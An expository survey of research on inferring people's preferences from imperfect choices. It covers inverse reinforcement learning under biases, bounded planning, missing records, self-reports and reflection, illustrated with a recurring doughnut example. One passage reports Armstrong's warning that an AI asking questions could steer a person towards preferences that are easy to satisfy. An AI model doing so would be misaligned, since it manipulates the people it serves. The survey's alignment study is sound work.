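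The errors were much less severe in Hong and colleagues' experiments. On three small grids, they simulated agents that were short-sighted or underestimated how often they would slip. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated agents that misjudged the power of their engines or were still learning. The error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the error in the observer's model of the agent. They then recorded ten people playing the game, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The observer had to infer the position of the landing pad, and it did so more accurately as the researchers moved its model from near-perfect play towards a policy trained to imitate these players.

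This is encouraging, but the observer had only one number to infer, and every change moved the model directly towards the truth. Researchers trying to improve a model of human error don't usually know which changes will do that. Skalse and Abate also object to the way Hong and colleagues measure errors in rewards. If a doughnut is worth 0.01 more than fruit to Ana and the observer infers that it is worth 0.01 less, the squared error is tiny, but he wrongly concludes that she prefers fruit.

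### What irrational choices can reveal

If the observer has the right model, irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and the illusion of control. They used simulations because checking an inference about a real person would require already knowing what that person wanted.

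In one experiment, a driver had to merge into traffic, and the observer had to work out which of four reward functions she had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, but otherwise merged normally. Watching her raised the observer's probability for the true reward function from a quarter to about a half. Chan and colleagues found similar effects in 20 randomly generated environments. With enough data and a correct model, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did, the exception being a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

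An observer who assumed noisy rationality instead could make worse inferences than one who ignored the behaviour altogether. For example, a short-sighted walker heads for a small reward nearby because she doesn't see the larger one further off. An observer who attributes her errors to noise concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. In many of the simulations, the observer did much better by assuming the right kind of irrationality, even with the wrong degree of it.

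Ana's case shows that a helper can assume the right kind of error and still bring her the wrong snack. Suppose the smell of frying multiplies her odds of buying a doughnut by eleven. Her odds are four to one with the smell, so they would be four to eleven without it, and a helper who knew this could correctly infer that she prefers fruit by about 1. A helper who thought the smell only tripled her odds would put them at four to three without it and wrongly conclude that she prefers doughnuts.

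### When the record is incomplete

An observer can also go wrong when the record is incomplete. If the fruit stall was shut on the eight mornings when Ana bought doughnuts, those purchases provide no evidence about which snack she prefers, but a helper who thought both stalls were open would still arrive at odds of 400 to 1.

Medical records often omit things that the doctor could see. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but nobody records the blood pressure. An observer who relies on the records might conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors get it wrong a quarter of the time.

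Benac and colleagues developed a method that estimates how much information might be missing. It first finds the reward function that best explains the recorded choices, then looks for the smallest adjustments to each patient's rewards that would make the remaining choices look nearly optimal. In simulated navigation tasks where they knew what they had hidden, the adjustments were about the same size whether one hidden fact governed one decision or two (1.2 and 1.1), and larger when two separate facts each governed a decision (2.7).

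They also applied the method to real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, clinicians could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither.

| What the observer could see | Choices matched before adjustment | Choices matched after adjustment | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and some uninformative measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
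| All 14 recorded measurements and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

The adjustment shrank when the observer could see useful measurements and hardly changed when she could see only uninformative ones, as it should if it reflects missing information. The improvement in matching is weaker evidence, because the method can use up to 120 numbers to adjust the rewards for each patient's stay, so we would expect a closer match even if the record were complete. The method also assumes that the clinicians chose nearly optimally. If some of them gave a drug out of habit when fluids would have been better, the method would attribute those choices to something they had seen at the bedside.

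## Can an observer learn an agent's errors and preferences together?

An observer who doesn't know what kinds of mistakes an agent makes can try to infer them from its behaviour, along with its preferences. If she allows every possible kind of mistake, any preferences will fit the behaviour, so she has to restrict which combinations of preferences and mistakes she considers. When an odd preference and a mistake would explain the same behaviour, this restriction determines which one she infers.

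### Temptation on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) restricts the agent's errors to false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting and random slips. In its example, a walker looks for lunch in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain.

If she is a hyperbolic discounter, her route depends on whether she knows it. A naive discounter expects to weigh her options later as she weighs them now, while a sophisticated one correctly predicts that a doughnut will seem more attractive when she is standing next to it.

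Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to her and a meal at the café 24, and that she weights a reward t minutes away by 1/(1 + t). One doughnut shop is two minutes away. The other is three minutes away in the opposite direction, on the short route to the café. The café is five minutes away by that route and six by a detour that avoids both doughnut shops.

| Where she could eat | Value when she sets out | Value at the door of the doughnut shop on her way |
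|---|---|---|
| Nearest doughnut shop | 10/3 = 3.3 | 10/6 = 1.7 |
| Doughnut shop on the way | 10/4 = 2.5 | 10 |
| Café, by the short route | 24/6 = 4 | 24/3 = 8 |
| Café, by the detour | 24/7 = 3.4 | |

The naive walker sets out for the café by the short route but goes into the doughnut shop on the way. The sophisticated walker foresees that she would do the same and get only a doughnut worth 2.5, so she takes the detour. If the detour took seven minutes, the café would be worth 3 to her and she would settle for the nearest doughnut shop.

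The naive walker's route is informative because someone with steady preferences would not take it. Such a person would either go to the nearest doughnut shop or keep walking to the café. An observer who knows that the walker is naive and values a doughnut at 10 can work out what the meal is worth to her. If it were worth less than 20, she would have gone to the nearest doughnut shop, and if it were worth more than 30, she would have resisted the one on her way. So she values the meal at between 20 and 30, which is more than she values the doughnut she ate.

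Evans and colleagues' program uses Bayes' rule to make this kind of inference. It compares many possible walkers, who differ in how they value the restaurants, which ones they think are open, how steeply they discount, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how often they slip. It starts with all values within fixed ranges equally likely. From the naive route, it inferred that the walker was either naive or very erratic. For the detour, if the noodle shop was closed, another possible explanation was that she had been heading there without knowing it was closed.

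In another test, Evans and colleagues gave the program data on three walks. The walker ate doughnuts on two and took the detour to the café on the third. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A version that did not allow for time-inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise. The first program's probability rose when Evans and colleagues lowered its initial probability that a walker was very erratic, so the answer depends partly on how common the observer assumes random slips are.

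Evans and colleagues also showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54% of the answers favoured the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this could be an even split. In a separate experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the café, and who knew she had accurate information, rated temptation as the best explanation of the naive route. People without this background more often suggested that she didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop or liked the further one better. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation.

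These comparisons show that the program's inferences about an invented walker roughly match people's. Because the walker has no real preferences, the comparisons can't show whether either set of inferences is correct. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority. Their method could still help Ana's friend. If Ana sometimes crossed the road and so avoided the doughnut stall, temptation would become a more plausible explanation, although she might just prefer the sunny side.

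### Learning the planner from examples

Any list of errors will omit some, so in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn errors from behaviour without one. They describe a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes she is noisily rational cannot tell which explanation is right.

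Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, turning a map and a reward function into a policy. An observer can then adjust the rewards until the network's policy matches the one she has seen. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks, but this still allows a planner that pursues the opposite of every reward. They therefore tried two further assumptions:

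- **Some known rewards.** The observer knows what the agent wants in 7,000 tasks. She trains the planner on those and then infers the rewards in 1,000 others.
- **A start near rationality.** The observer knows none of the rewards. She first trains the network to imitate a simulated perfect agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

They tested both versions on twelve kinds of simulated walker, including short-sighted, overconfident and hyperbolically discounting ones, in small mazes. The scores below show what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

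| How the observer models the walker | Average over all twelve kinds | Perfect walker | Noisily rational walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network trained to be noisily rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Network that starts near rationality | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Network that learns with neither aid | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
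| Exact calculation, with a nearly optimal walker | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, because an exact calculation scored 98.1% on the perfect walker. That conclusion depends on the kind of walker. The exact calculation did best on all six kinds without added noise, even those with a bias it ignored, but it did far worse than the learned planners on four of the six noisy kinds. An observer who doesn't know how erratic people are might reasonably prefer the learned planner.

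In new mazes with the same rewards but different walls, the network with neither aid predicted 72% of the perfect walker's moves, more than any other version did. However, the rewards it inferred were almost worthless.

Learning from known rewards requires someone to supply them. It also assumes that people use the same planner across tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a very strong assumption because people may plan differently when the task changes. Starting with a near-rational planner won't help if the agent's errors are large. If Ana gives in to temptation on eight mornings out of ten, an observer who starts by assuming she is nearly rational will at first conclude that she prefers doughnuts.

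### False beliefs about how things work

An observer who suspects a false belief can learn a lot from watching the agent do a task with a known goal. Suppose a colleague asks Ana to bring back some fresh fruit. If she walks past the fruit stall to the supermarket, she probably thinks the stall's fruit is stale. If she buys from the stall, something other than a false belief explains why she usually buys doughnuts, which could be preference or temptation.

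In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) turned this idea into an algorithm. They assume that a person chooses nearly optimally given what she expects her actions to do, but that her expectations may be wrong. The observer infers these expectations from tasks with known goals and then uses them to infer what the person wants in other tasks.

Knowing one of an agent's goals isn't enough to infer her beliefs from her behaviour. If she steers badly towards a target, she might believe that every button leads straight there, which would explain anything she pressed. With several known targets, one set of beliefs has to explain how she steers towards all of them. Reddy and colleagues simulated a user on a 49-square grid who had mixed up the controls, so that pressing "left", for instance, moved her down. The more targets they included, the more accurately their algorithm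 recovered her beliefs. A standard IRL method could then use those beliefs to infer her rewards, which it failed to do when it assumed that she understood the controls. An algorithm that tried to infer beliefs and rewards together, without known goals, did better than chance but much worse than this two-step method.

They also recorded twelve people playing the spacecraft game Lunar Lander. Like the players in Hong and colleagues' study, they often crashed as though they underestimated gravity. Their choices would have made more sense in a slower game. The researchers' assistance program calculated where each key press would have taken the craft in the slower game, then steered it there in the real one. With this help, the players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the craft carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point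 scale.

This is good evidence that the assistant helped, but weaker evidence that the players had false beliefs. Someone who understood the physics but had slow reactions might play the same way. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people might also know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. The assistant could help without determining which explanation was right because the players' goal of landing was already known.

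### Plans that stop too soon

Under noisy rationality, the chance of a mistake depends only on how much worse off it leaves the agent. But people also make mistakes because the right choice is hard to find. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a player who wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. She uses her first key on a door that brings her closer to the gem, and only then discovers that she can't open the next one. An observer who assumed that she plans well might conclude that she never wanted the gem, because no successful plan for getting it begins that way.

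In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, an agent examines a limited number of positions, heads for one that looks promising and plans again when it gets there. The limit varies at random. After each position, the agent either continues, with probability q, or feels like giving up, and it stops searching the rth time it feels like giving up. With q = 0.95 and r = 2, it examines 38 positions on average.

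The observer keeps a collection of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and gives less weight to those that predict the wrong moves. She extends a plan only when the agent reaches its end, so she needn't work out the best way to reach every goal in advance. The method inferred goals more accurately than a Bayesian IRL method, often with far less computation. It could also infer goals when the agent turned back or got stuck. However, it assumes that each partial plan is an attempt to reach one of the goals on the observer's list.

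Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, also infer how far each agent searches. Suppose an agent chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find. In another maze the orange star is no further away, but the route is harder to work out, and the agent goes to the blue star. A limited search can explain the difference, but noisy rationality can't, because the value of each star and the length of the best route are the same in both mazes. The limited-search explanation also suggests that a hint about the first turn would help.

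An observer can compare many possible limits with little computation. Searching twenty steps ahead requires searching one step ahead first, then two, so a single calculation gives the predictions for every limit up to twenty. Jacob and colleagues tested this on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. Their method recovered these limits almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for noisy rationality.

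They attribute the remaining prediction errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards. So even when the observer's model had generated the behaviour, the method was better at inferring how far the agents planned than what they wanted. It also matched or outperformed noisy rationality on human chess games and on a game in which people describe colours to a partner. The limits it inferred correlated with the players' skill. But the players in these games all had the same goal, which the observer knew.

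Neither model is much use for Ana, who can see both stalls and has nothing to search for.

### Overlooked objects and changing foresight

Drivers can also make mistakes because they fail to notice something. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, suppose that a driver plans with only some of the objects around her. The probability that she considers a particular set of objects C is

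P(C) ∝ exp( V(C) − |C| + H(C) )

V(C) is the reward she would really get if she took only those objects into account when planning. |C| is the number of objects, which represents mental effort, and H(C) is her bias towards or against noticing each type of object.

Attending to a parked car that doesn't affect her route adds 1 to the effort and nothing to V, so without a bias the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that she ignores it. If overlooking the car would cause a crash and lower V by 100, even a bias of −50 won't make her overlook it. This is why Banerjee and colleagues recovered biases about parked cars less accurately than biases about ice or traffic cones, which are less harmful to overlook.

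They then used ten scenes from real traffic recordings by Waymo, the driverless-car company. They could reliably recover the biases of 215 simulated drivers from about twelve minutes of driving each. They haven't yet tested the method on human drivers. They also assumed they knew the drivers' rewards, so they inferred only errors, not preferences.

One of their experiments compares explaining behaviour by an error with explaining it by an odd preference. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice and crossed two icy patches about equally often. They fitted an IRL model that could give her a bonus for driving on ice. The fitted driver was more erratic, sometimes failed to reach her destination and mostly crossed only one of the patches. The odd preference therefore explained her behaviour less well than the error did, but they had allowed only a few kinds of odd preference, and a more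 flexible reward function might have fitted better.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards from the behaviour of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Its method learns one reward function and several policies that plan different distances ahead, then estimates how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

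| Share of actions predicted correctly | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| IRL with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| IRL with foresight that varies | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary improved the predictions, but plain imitation was still more accurate. The better model of planning had little effect on the inferred preferences. The rewards inferred with it correlated with those from the standard method at about 0.75 for the road crossing and 0.86 for the highway, not much lower than the correlation between repeated runs of either method.

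Kim and colleagues looked for independent evidence that they had measured foresight. More anxious pedestrians showed less variation in inferred foresight (a correlation of −0.30), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for participants' scores. On the highway, more impulsive drivers changed their foresight more when they came close to another car (a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment). That measure varied a lot between training runs, so these results are only weak support. The method also assumes that a person's rewards don't depend on how far ahead she is looking. If a nearby car made a pedestrian panic and want only to get off the road, the method might record this as a change in her foresight.

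### Agents who are still learning, and groups of imperfect ones

People may also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before deciding that she likes thrillers best. They first assume only that her average regret per film, which is how much she loses compared with always watching her favourite kind, shrinks towards zero. If each film is worth between 0 and 1 to her, and her total regret over 10,000 films is at most 100, then an observer who always guesses that her most recent choice was her favourite kind would lose at most 101 by choosing for her.

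The observer can't learn much else from this assumption. A woman who watches only thrillers has no regret whether she dislikes all other films or likes all films equally. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if her choices settle into noisy rationality and the observer knows β, the observer can learn how much she likes each kind of film, up to a constant, from how often she watches it.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, don't need anyone to choose well. The observer states the most that each person could be losing through bad choices, and keeps every reward function that respects all of these limits. Suppose that Ana's sister has the same tastes but buys fruit nine days out of ten, and that neither snack is worth less than 0 or more than 1 to them. If the observer thinks that each sister loses at most 0.1 a morning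 on average, she can work out how much more a doughnut could be worth than fruit:

| Whose purchases she uses | Value of a doughnut minus value of fruit |
|---|---|
| Ana's | Between −0.125 and 0.5 |
| Her sister's | Between −1 and 0.11 |
| Both | Between −0.125 and 0.11 |

The sisters' choices together narrow the range, even though at least one sister often chooses badly. But the result depends on the limit on losses. If fruit is worth 1 to Ana and a doughnut 0, she loses 0.8 a morning, so a limit of 0.1 would rule out her true preferences. A limit of 0.8 would allow them, but her purchases would then not rule out any preferences.

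The remaining range also includes zero, which would mean the sisters don't care what they eat. From this range, Kim and colleagues pick the rewards that make people's average behaviour look best compared with a poor policy, such as choosing at random. For Ana alone, this gives the strongest preference for doughnuts in the range. Together, the sisters buy fruit slightly more often than doughnuts, so including both switches the inferred preference to fruit.

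In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, twenty simulated guides each knew only one of the twenty shortcuts in a grid. As the number of guides rose from one to twenty, the regret of the truly best policy, measured by the inferred rewards, fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, the method Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes, the regret hardly changed (0.564 to 0.550). Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model to judge arithmetic from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five calculator tools. On average, the model ranked a correct solution above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the maximum entropy method. They acknowledge that the demonstrators' limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest assuming loose limits at first and tightening them while checking the results.

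### Where each method would fail

Each method could explain the behaviour of the agent in the last column, but would get its preferences or errors wrong.

| Method | What breaks the tie | Agent on which it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | The only errors are false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting and random slips | A walker who enters the doughnut shop out of habit |
| Shah and colleagues, with known rewards | The agent plans in the same way whether or not the observer knows the rewards | A woman who is sensible about money but gives in to doughnuts |
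| Shah and colleagues, with a start near rationality | The agent's errors are small | Ana, if she gives in to temptation on most mornings |
| Reddy and colleagues | The observer knows some goals, and the agent acts well on its beliefs | A pilot who understands gravity but reacts slowly |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Every partial plan aims at a goal on the observer's list | A player who opens doors out of curiosity |
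| Jacob and colleagues | The agent uses a known search method and stops early | Someone who could solve the maze but finds it tedious |
| Banerjee and colleagues | The observer knows the rewards | A driver who sees the ice and enjoys skidding |
| Kim, Jeong and colleagues | The rewards are the same however far ahead the agent looks | A pedestrian who wants different things when a car is close |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | The agent eventually chooses well, or with a known amount of noise | A viewer who settles on thrillers without trying the westerns she would have loved |
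| Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues | The observer knows a limit on how badly each person chooses | Ana, if she loses 0.8 a morning and the observer allows for 0.1 |

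## What besides choices could settle what a person prefers?

Every method in the table relies on a normative assumption that its designers couldn't have derived from observed behaviour. People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must already share some of these assumptions, and hope that a few of these assumptions will let an algorithm infer the rest from data.

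An observer might find such assumptions by looking inside the agent, by asking her what she wants, by trusting only the choices she makes under good conditions, or by copying the way people interpret one another. Each method provides evidence beyond the choices alone, but someone still has to decide how to interpret that evidence.

### Reading Alice's algorithm

In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. If she calls, they show their cards and the better hand wins the money. Alice has a full house of three kings and two tens, which Bob can beat only if he holds the other two tens, one of 990 possible pairs. Going by the cards alone, Alice is almost certain to win, but Bob has been betting very confidently.

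Suppose Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and expects to win, judging by the cards. Or perhaps she wants Bob's affection, and his confidence leads her to expect that she will lose and flatter him. Her call fits both explanations, even though their reward functions are exact opposites for this hand.

Suppose we can read the program Alice follows. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. Another estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both programs call here, but the first seems to belong to someone who wants money and the second to someone who wants Bob.

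We could also tell these two programs apart by dealing more hands, since only the second would call with poor cards against a confident Bob. But Armstrong argues in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that an agent could want Bob and still behave, in every situation, exactly as a money-lover would. We don't consider such an agent because she doesn't fit our idea of a human being. Dealing more hands would never distinguish her from a money-lover, but reading her program might.

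Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest. Suppose the second program's variables have no meaningful names. We see a number that falls when Bob looks confident, and an instruction to call when it is below a half. If the number is Alice's chance of winning, she is trying to lose. If it is her chance of losing, she takes Bob's confidence for a bluff and is trying to win.

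Armstrong suggests interpreting such a number by checking what it predicts. If Bob usually has good cards when he looks confident, the number will rise and fall with Alice's real chance of winning, which favours the first reading. But the number would change in the same way if Alice were greedy and wrong about when Bob bluffs. To rule this out, we must assume that her estimates are mostly accurate, which is close to Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs.

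Brains have no variable names, so Armstrong proposes looking in them instead for mental models of situations and for the person's judgements that one situation is better than another. A commenter on his post objected that an observer would also have to work out whose judgements they were. For example, when Ana imagines what her sister would like for breakfast, her brain probably contains a small model of her sister, with its own likes and dislikes. The commenter also predicted that most neuroscientists wouldn't expect to be able to read such models within ten years, and Armstrong agreed that this use of neuroscience was mostly science fiction for now. The commenter was still more optimistic about this approach than about any other way for an AI to learn people's values.

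### Asking people what they want

It would be easier to ask Ana what she wants. Armstrong's research agenda includes a way to use people's answers, and he discusses the agenda in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). An AI would do most of the work of inferring someone's preferences, but people would have to give it the right assumptions.

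The agenda starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in her head between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. Some are about her other preferences, and Armstrong calls these meta-preferences. For example, Ana might wish that the smell of frying had less influence on her. The AI weights each partial preference by how strongly she holds it, uses the meta-preferences to adjust the other weights, and adds everything up into one utility function.

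Suppose Ana's enjoyment of doughnuts has a weight of 3 and her wish to eat healthily has a weight of 2. If her meta-preference halves the first weight to 1.5, the AI should bring her fruit. If it reduces that weight by only a quarter, to 2.25, the AI should bring her a doughnut. So the AI has to know how much Ana's opinion of her own appetite should count. Armstrong accepts that treating these mental comparisons as her preferences is itself a normative assumption that we choose to make.

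Most people have never thought about most of the comparisons the AI would need, so it would have to ask. But a question can create a preference, and a long conversation can create extreme ones. Armstrong therefore wants the AI to rely on brief hypothetical questions that influence the person as little as possible. He also warns against letting the AI ask questions while it is trying to satisfy the preferences it finds, because it could then gain by steering her towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

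Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Schuman and Ludwig (1983) in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. If someone asks Ana about her grandfather's heart attack and then about snacks, she may care more about her health than if the questions come in the opposite order. People are also partly blind to their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI can't simply adopt a person's own view of when she is being rational, because she could have formed a different view if she had a different history or had been asked in a different way.

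People's explanations of their past actions are also unreliable. Cushman (2019) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that people often act first, then invent beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and adopt them. If Ana buys a doughnut out of habit, she may tell her friend that she loves doughnuts, and from then on it may be true. But Cushman thinks these inventions are useful, because habits, instincts and social norms contain information that people haven't put into words. A woman who has always avoided a certain berry because her family did might decide that it is bad for her, and her family may have had a good reason for avoiding it. So Ana's friend shouldn't dismiss her explanation, but can't treat it as a report of what caused the purchase.

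Asking Ana what she regrets has a similar problem, because her answer may depend on when the friend asks. She might regret a doughnut just after eating it but wish at noon that she had bought two.

### Savage changes his mind

Careful reflection might be more reliable than a quick answer. The statistician Leonard Savage described how he reflected on his own choices in the Allais paradox, the set of gambles that Slovic and Tversky used. He had to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and separately between Gambles 3 and 4. His first preferences were for 1 and 4. To check them, he imagined that a draw from a hundred numbered tickets decided every prize:

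| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either choice, because both gambles in each pair pay the same if one of those tickets is drawn. On the other eleven tickets, the two pairs are identical. Savage therefore decided that he couldn't consistently prefer both Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. He found that he wouldn't give up a gift of $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

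The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that Savage had found his real preference. He already had two conflicting preferences, and his question about the gift gave him a third, which he trusted most and used to overrule one of the others. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think it is the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Someone who felt surer about Gamble 4 could have kept it and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

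If Savage has thought it over and wants Gamble 3, a helper has a good reason to give it to him. But it would be a mistake to say that he preferred it all along, or to switch to Gamble 3 on behalf of someone who hasn't thought it over.

### Which choices should count?

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choices as the guide to what is good for a person but don't give every choice the same authority. They describe each choice by the options available and by the conditions in which the person chose, such as the time of day, the order of a list or a number that someone has just mentioned. Their basic rule is:

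x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available.

The rule has to hold under all the conditions that count, and it can't rank options in a circle. Suppose it ranked doughnuts above fruit, fruit above juice, and juice above doughnuts. If all three were available, Ana couldn't choose any of them, because each would be ranked below another. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs of options without sometimes going against what a person chose.

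Because the rule is this cautious, it often gives no answer. Ana sometimes buys doughnuts and sometimes fruit from the same two stalls, so the rule ranks neither above the other. To get an answer more often, Bernheim and Rangel suggest leaving out choices in which the person misunderstood her options. She may have misunderstood them because her attention, memory or foresight failed, or because she was slow to learn from experience.

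Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made in suspect conditions that the person's choices in better conditions contradict. They give the example of a man who chooses one option when he hears both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If we discover that the room was dark, we should go by the choice he made when he heard the whole description. Similarly, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, though they know that the traffic comes from the right. We don't conclude from this that they want to be hit by a car.

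They apply the same reasoning to addiction. The brain has a system that learns which cues predict a reward, and they cite evidence that repeated drug use makes this system malfunction when the user meets cues associated with the drug. They would therefore ignore choices made around those cues and go by what the person chooses elsewhere, such as committing in advance to treatment.

If the smell of frying affected Ana like this, we could leave out every morning when she smelled it. In the week when the seller stopped frying, she bought fruit every day, so the rule would now rank fruit above doughnuts. But someone might reply that the smell reminds Ana how good doughnuts are, so we should leave out the mornings without it instead, and the rule would then give a different ranking.

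### Who decides which conditions mislead?

Bernheim and Rangel leave the analyst to decide which choices to exclude, and say this decision should rely on evidence from psychology and neuroscience as well as on choices. If reasonable people agree that a situation makes it hard to think clearly, the analyst can provisionally exclude choices made in it, and anyone who disagrees can check how the results change when those choices are included. This makes the assumption easy to see and to argue about, but people may still disagree after considering all the evidence.

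In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. With the delivery time held constant, they were more likely to choose unhealthy snacks, such as Mars bars, if they chose late in the afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Perhaps hunger distorted their judgement, or perhaps people who have just had lunch forget what hunger is like. The workers knew the snacks and when they usually got hungry, so it is hard to say that either group misunderstood its options.

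Bernheim and Rangel explain why letting the person decide which of her choices should count doesn't work for temptation. Ana would have to decide before she reached the stall, when she couldn't smell anything. But whether to trust decisions made at a distance is what is in dispute. We could ask her to choose who should settle that dispute, but that choice would raise the same question, and so would the next, with no natural place to stop.

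We also can't go by what Ana chooses most often, because an analyst can make almost any condition common or rare by describing it more finely. If he counts each moment at which she could plan tomorrow's snack as a separate condition, she may want fruit in nearly all of them, but if he counts the mornings when she actually buys something, she mostly chooses doughnuts. A rare condition can also be the best one for choosing, for instance if it is the only one in which someone has explained the options properly.

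Sometimes there is no sign of confusion. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) asked one group of students whether they would rather have a coffee mug or various sums of money. They gave mugs to another group and asked at what prices they would sell them. Students in both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, yet the median value was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. Losing a mug seems to feel worse than failing to gain one. Infante and colleagues point out that this explains the difference but doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

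Suppose one student would have given both of these answers. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks the mug above $3 and below $8, but doesn't rank it against $5. That seems right if she has no exact price in mind, but we still wouldn't know how much to compensate her if we broke the mug.

### How people read one another

People often agree about what someone else wants even when the evidence is thin. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people animations of a figure moving around a simple maze with three possible goals, and asked how likely it was that the figure wanted to reach each one. They compared the answers with estimates from programs that used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the route, assuming the figure planned with noisy rationality. The programs' estimates could match people's answers closely, especially if the figure was allowed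 to change its mind or have smaller goals along the way.

This suggests that ordinary people do something like inverse reinforcement learning. But the figure, like Evans and colleagues' walker, has no real preferences, so the experiment can't show whether people's inferences are correct.

Armstrong proposes giving the AI the assumptions that people make about one another. He notes that people tend to agree about when someone is angry, and that being drunk makes people less rational. He describes learning values as impossible in theory but doable in practice, since nobody would need to work out the assumptions from first principles.

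The commenter on his post replied that extracting people's assumptions is no easier than extracting their preferences. An AI would have to discover how Ana's friend interprets Ana, and the friend can make mistakes too. If she says that Ana looks happy, she may be misjudging Ana's mood or correctly judging something else. Armstrong agreed, but he didn't think the task was insoluble. He also saw an advantage in it, because an AI that learned how people interpret one another could apply this to anybody, whereas learning Ana's preferences would help only with Ana.

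The commenter also objected that the friend may believe Ana wants doughnuts but would change her mind if she knew more or thought about it longer. An AI that copied the friend's current way of reading people would also copy her mistake. To avoid this, it would need to know how the friend would revise her opinion, which brings back the difficulties with reflection.

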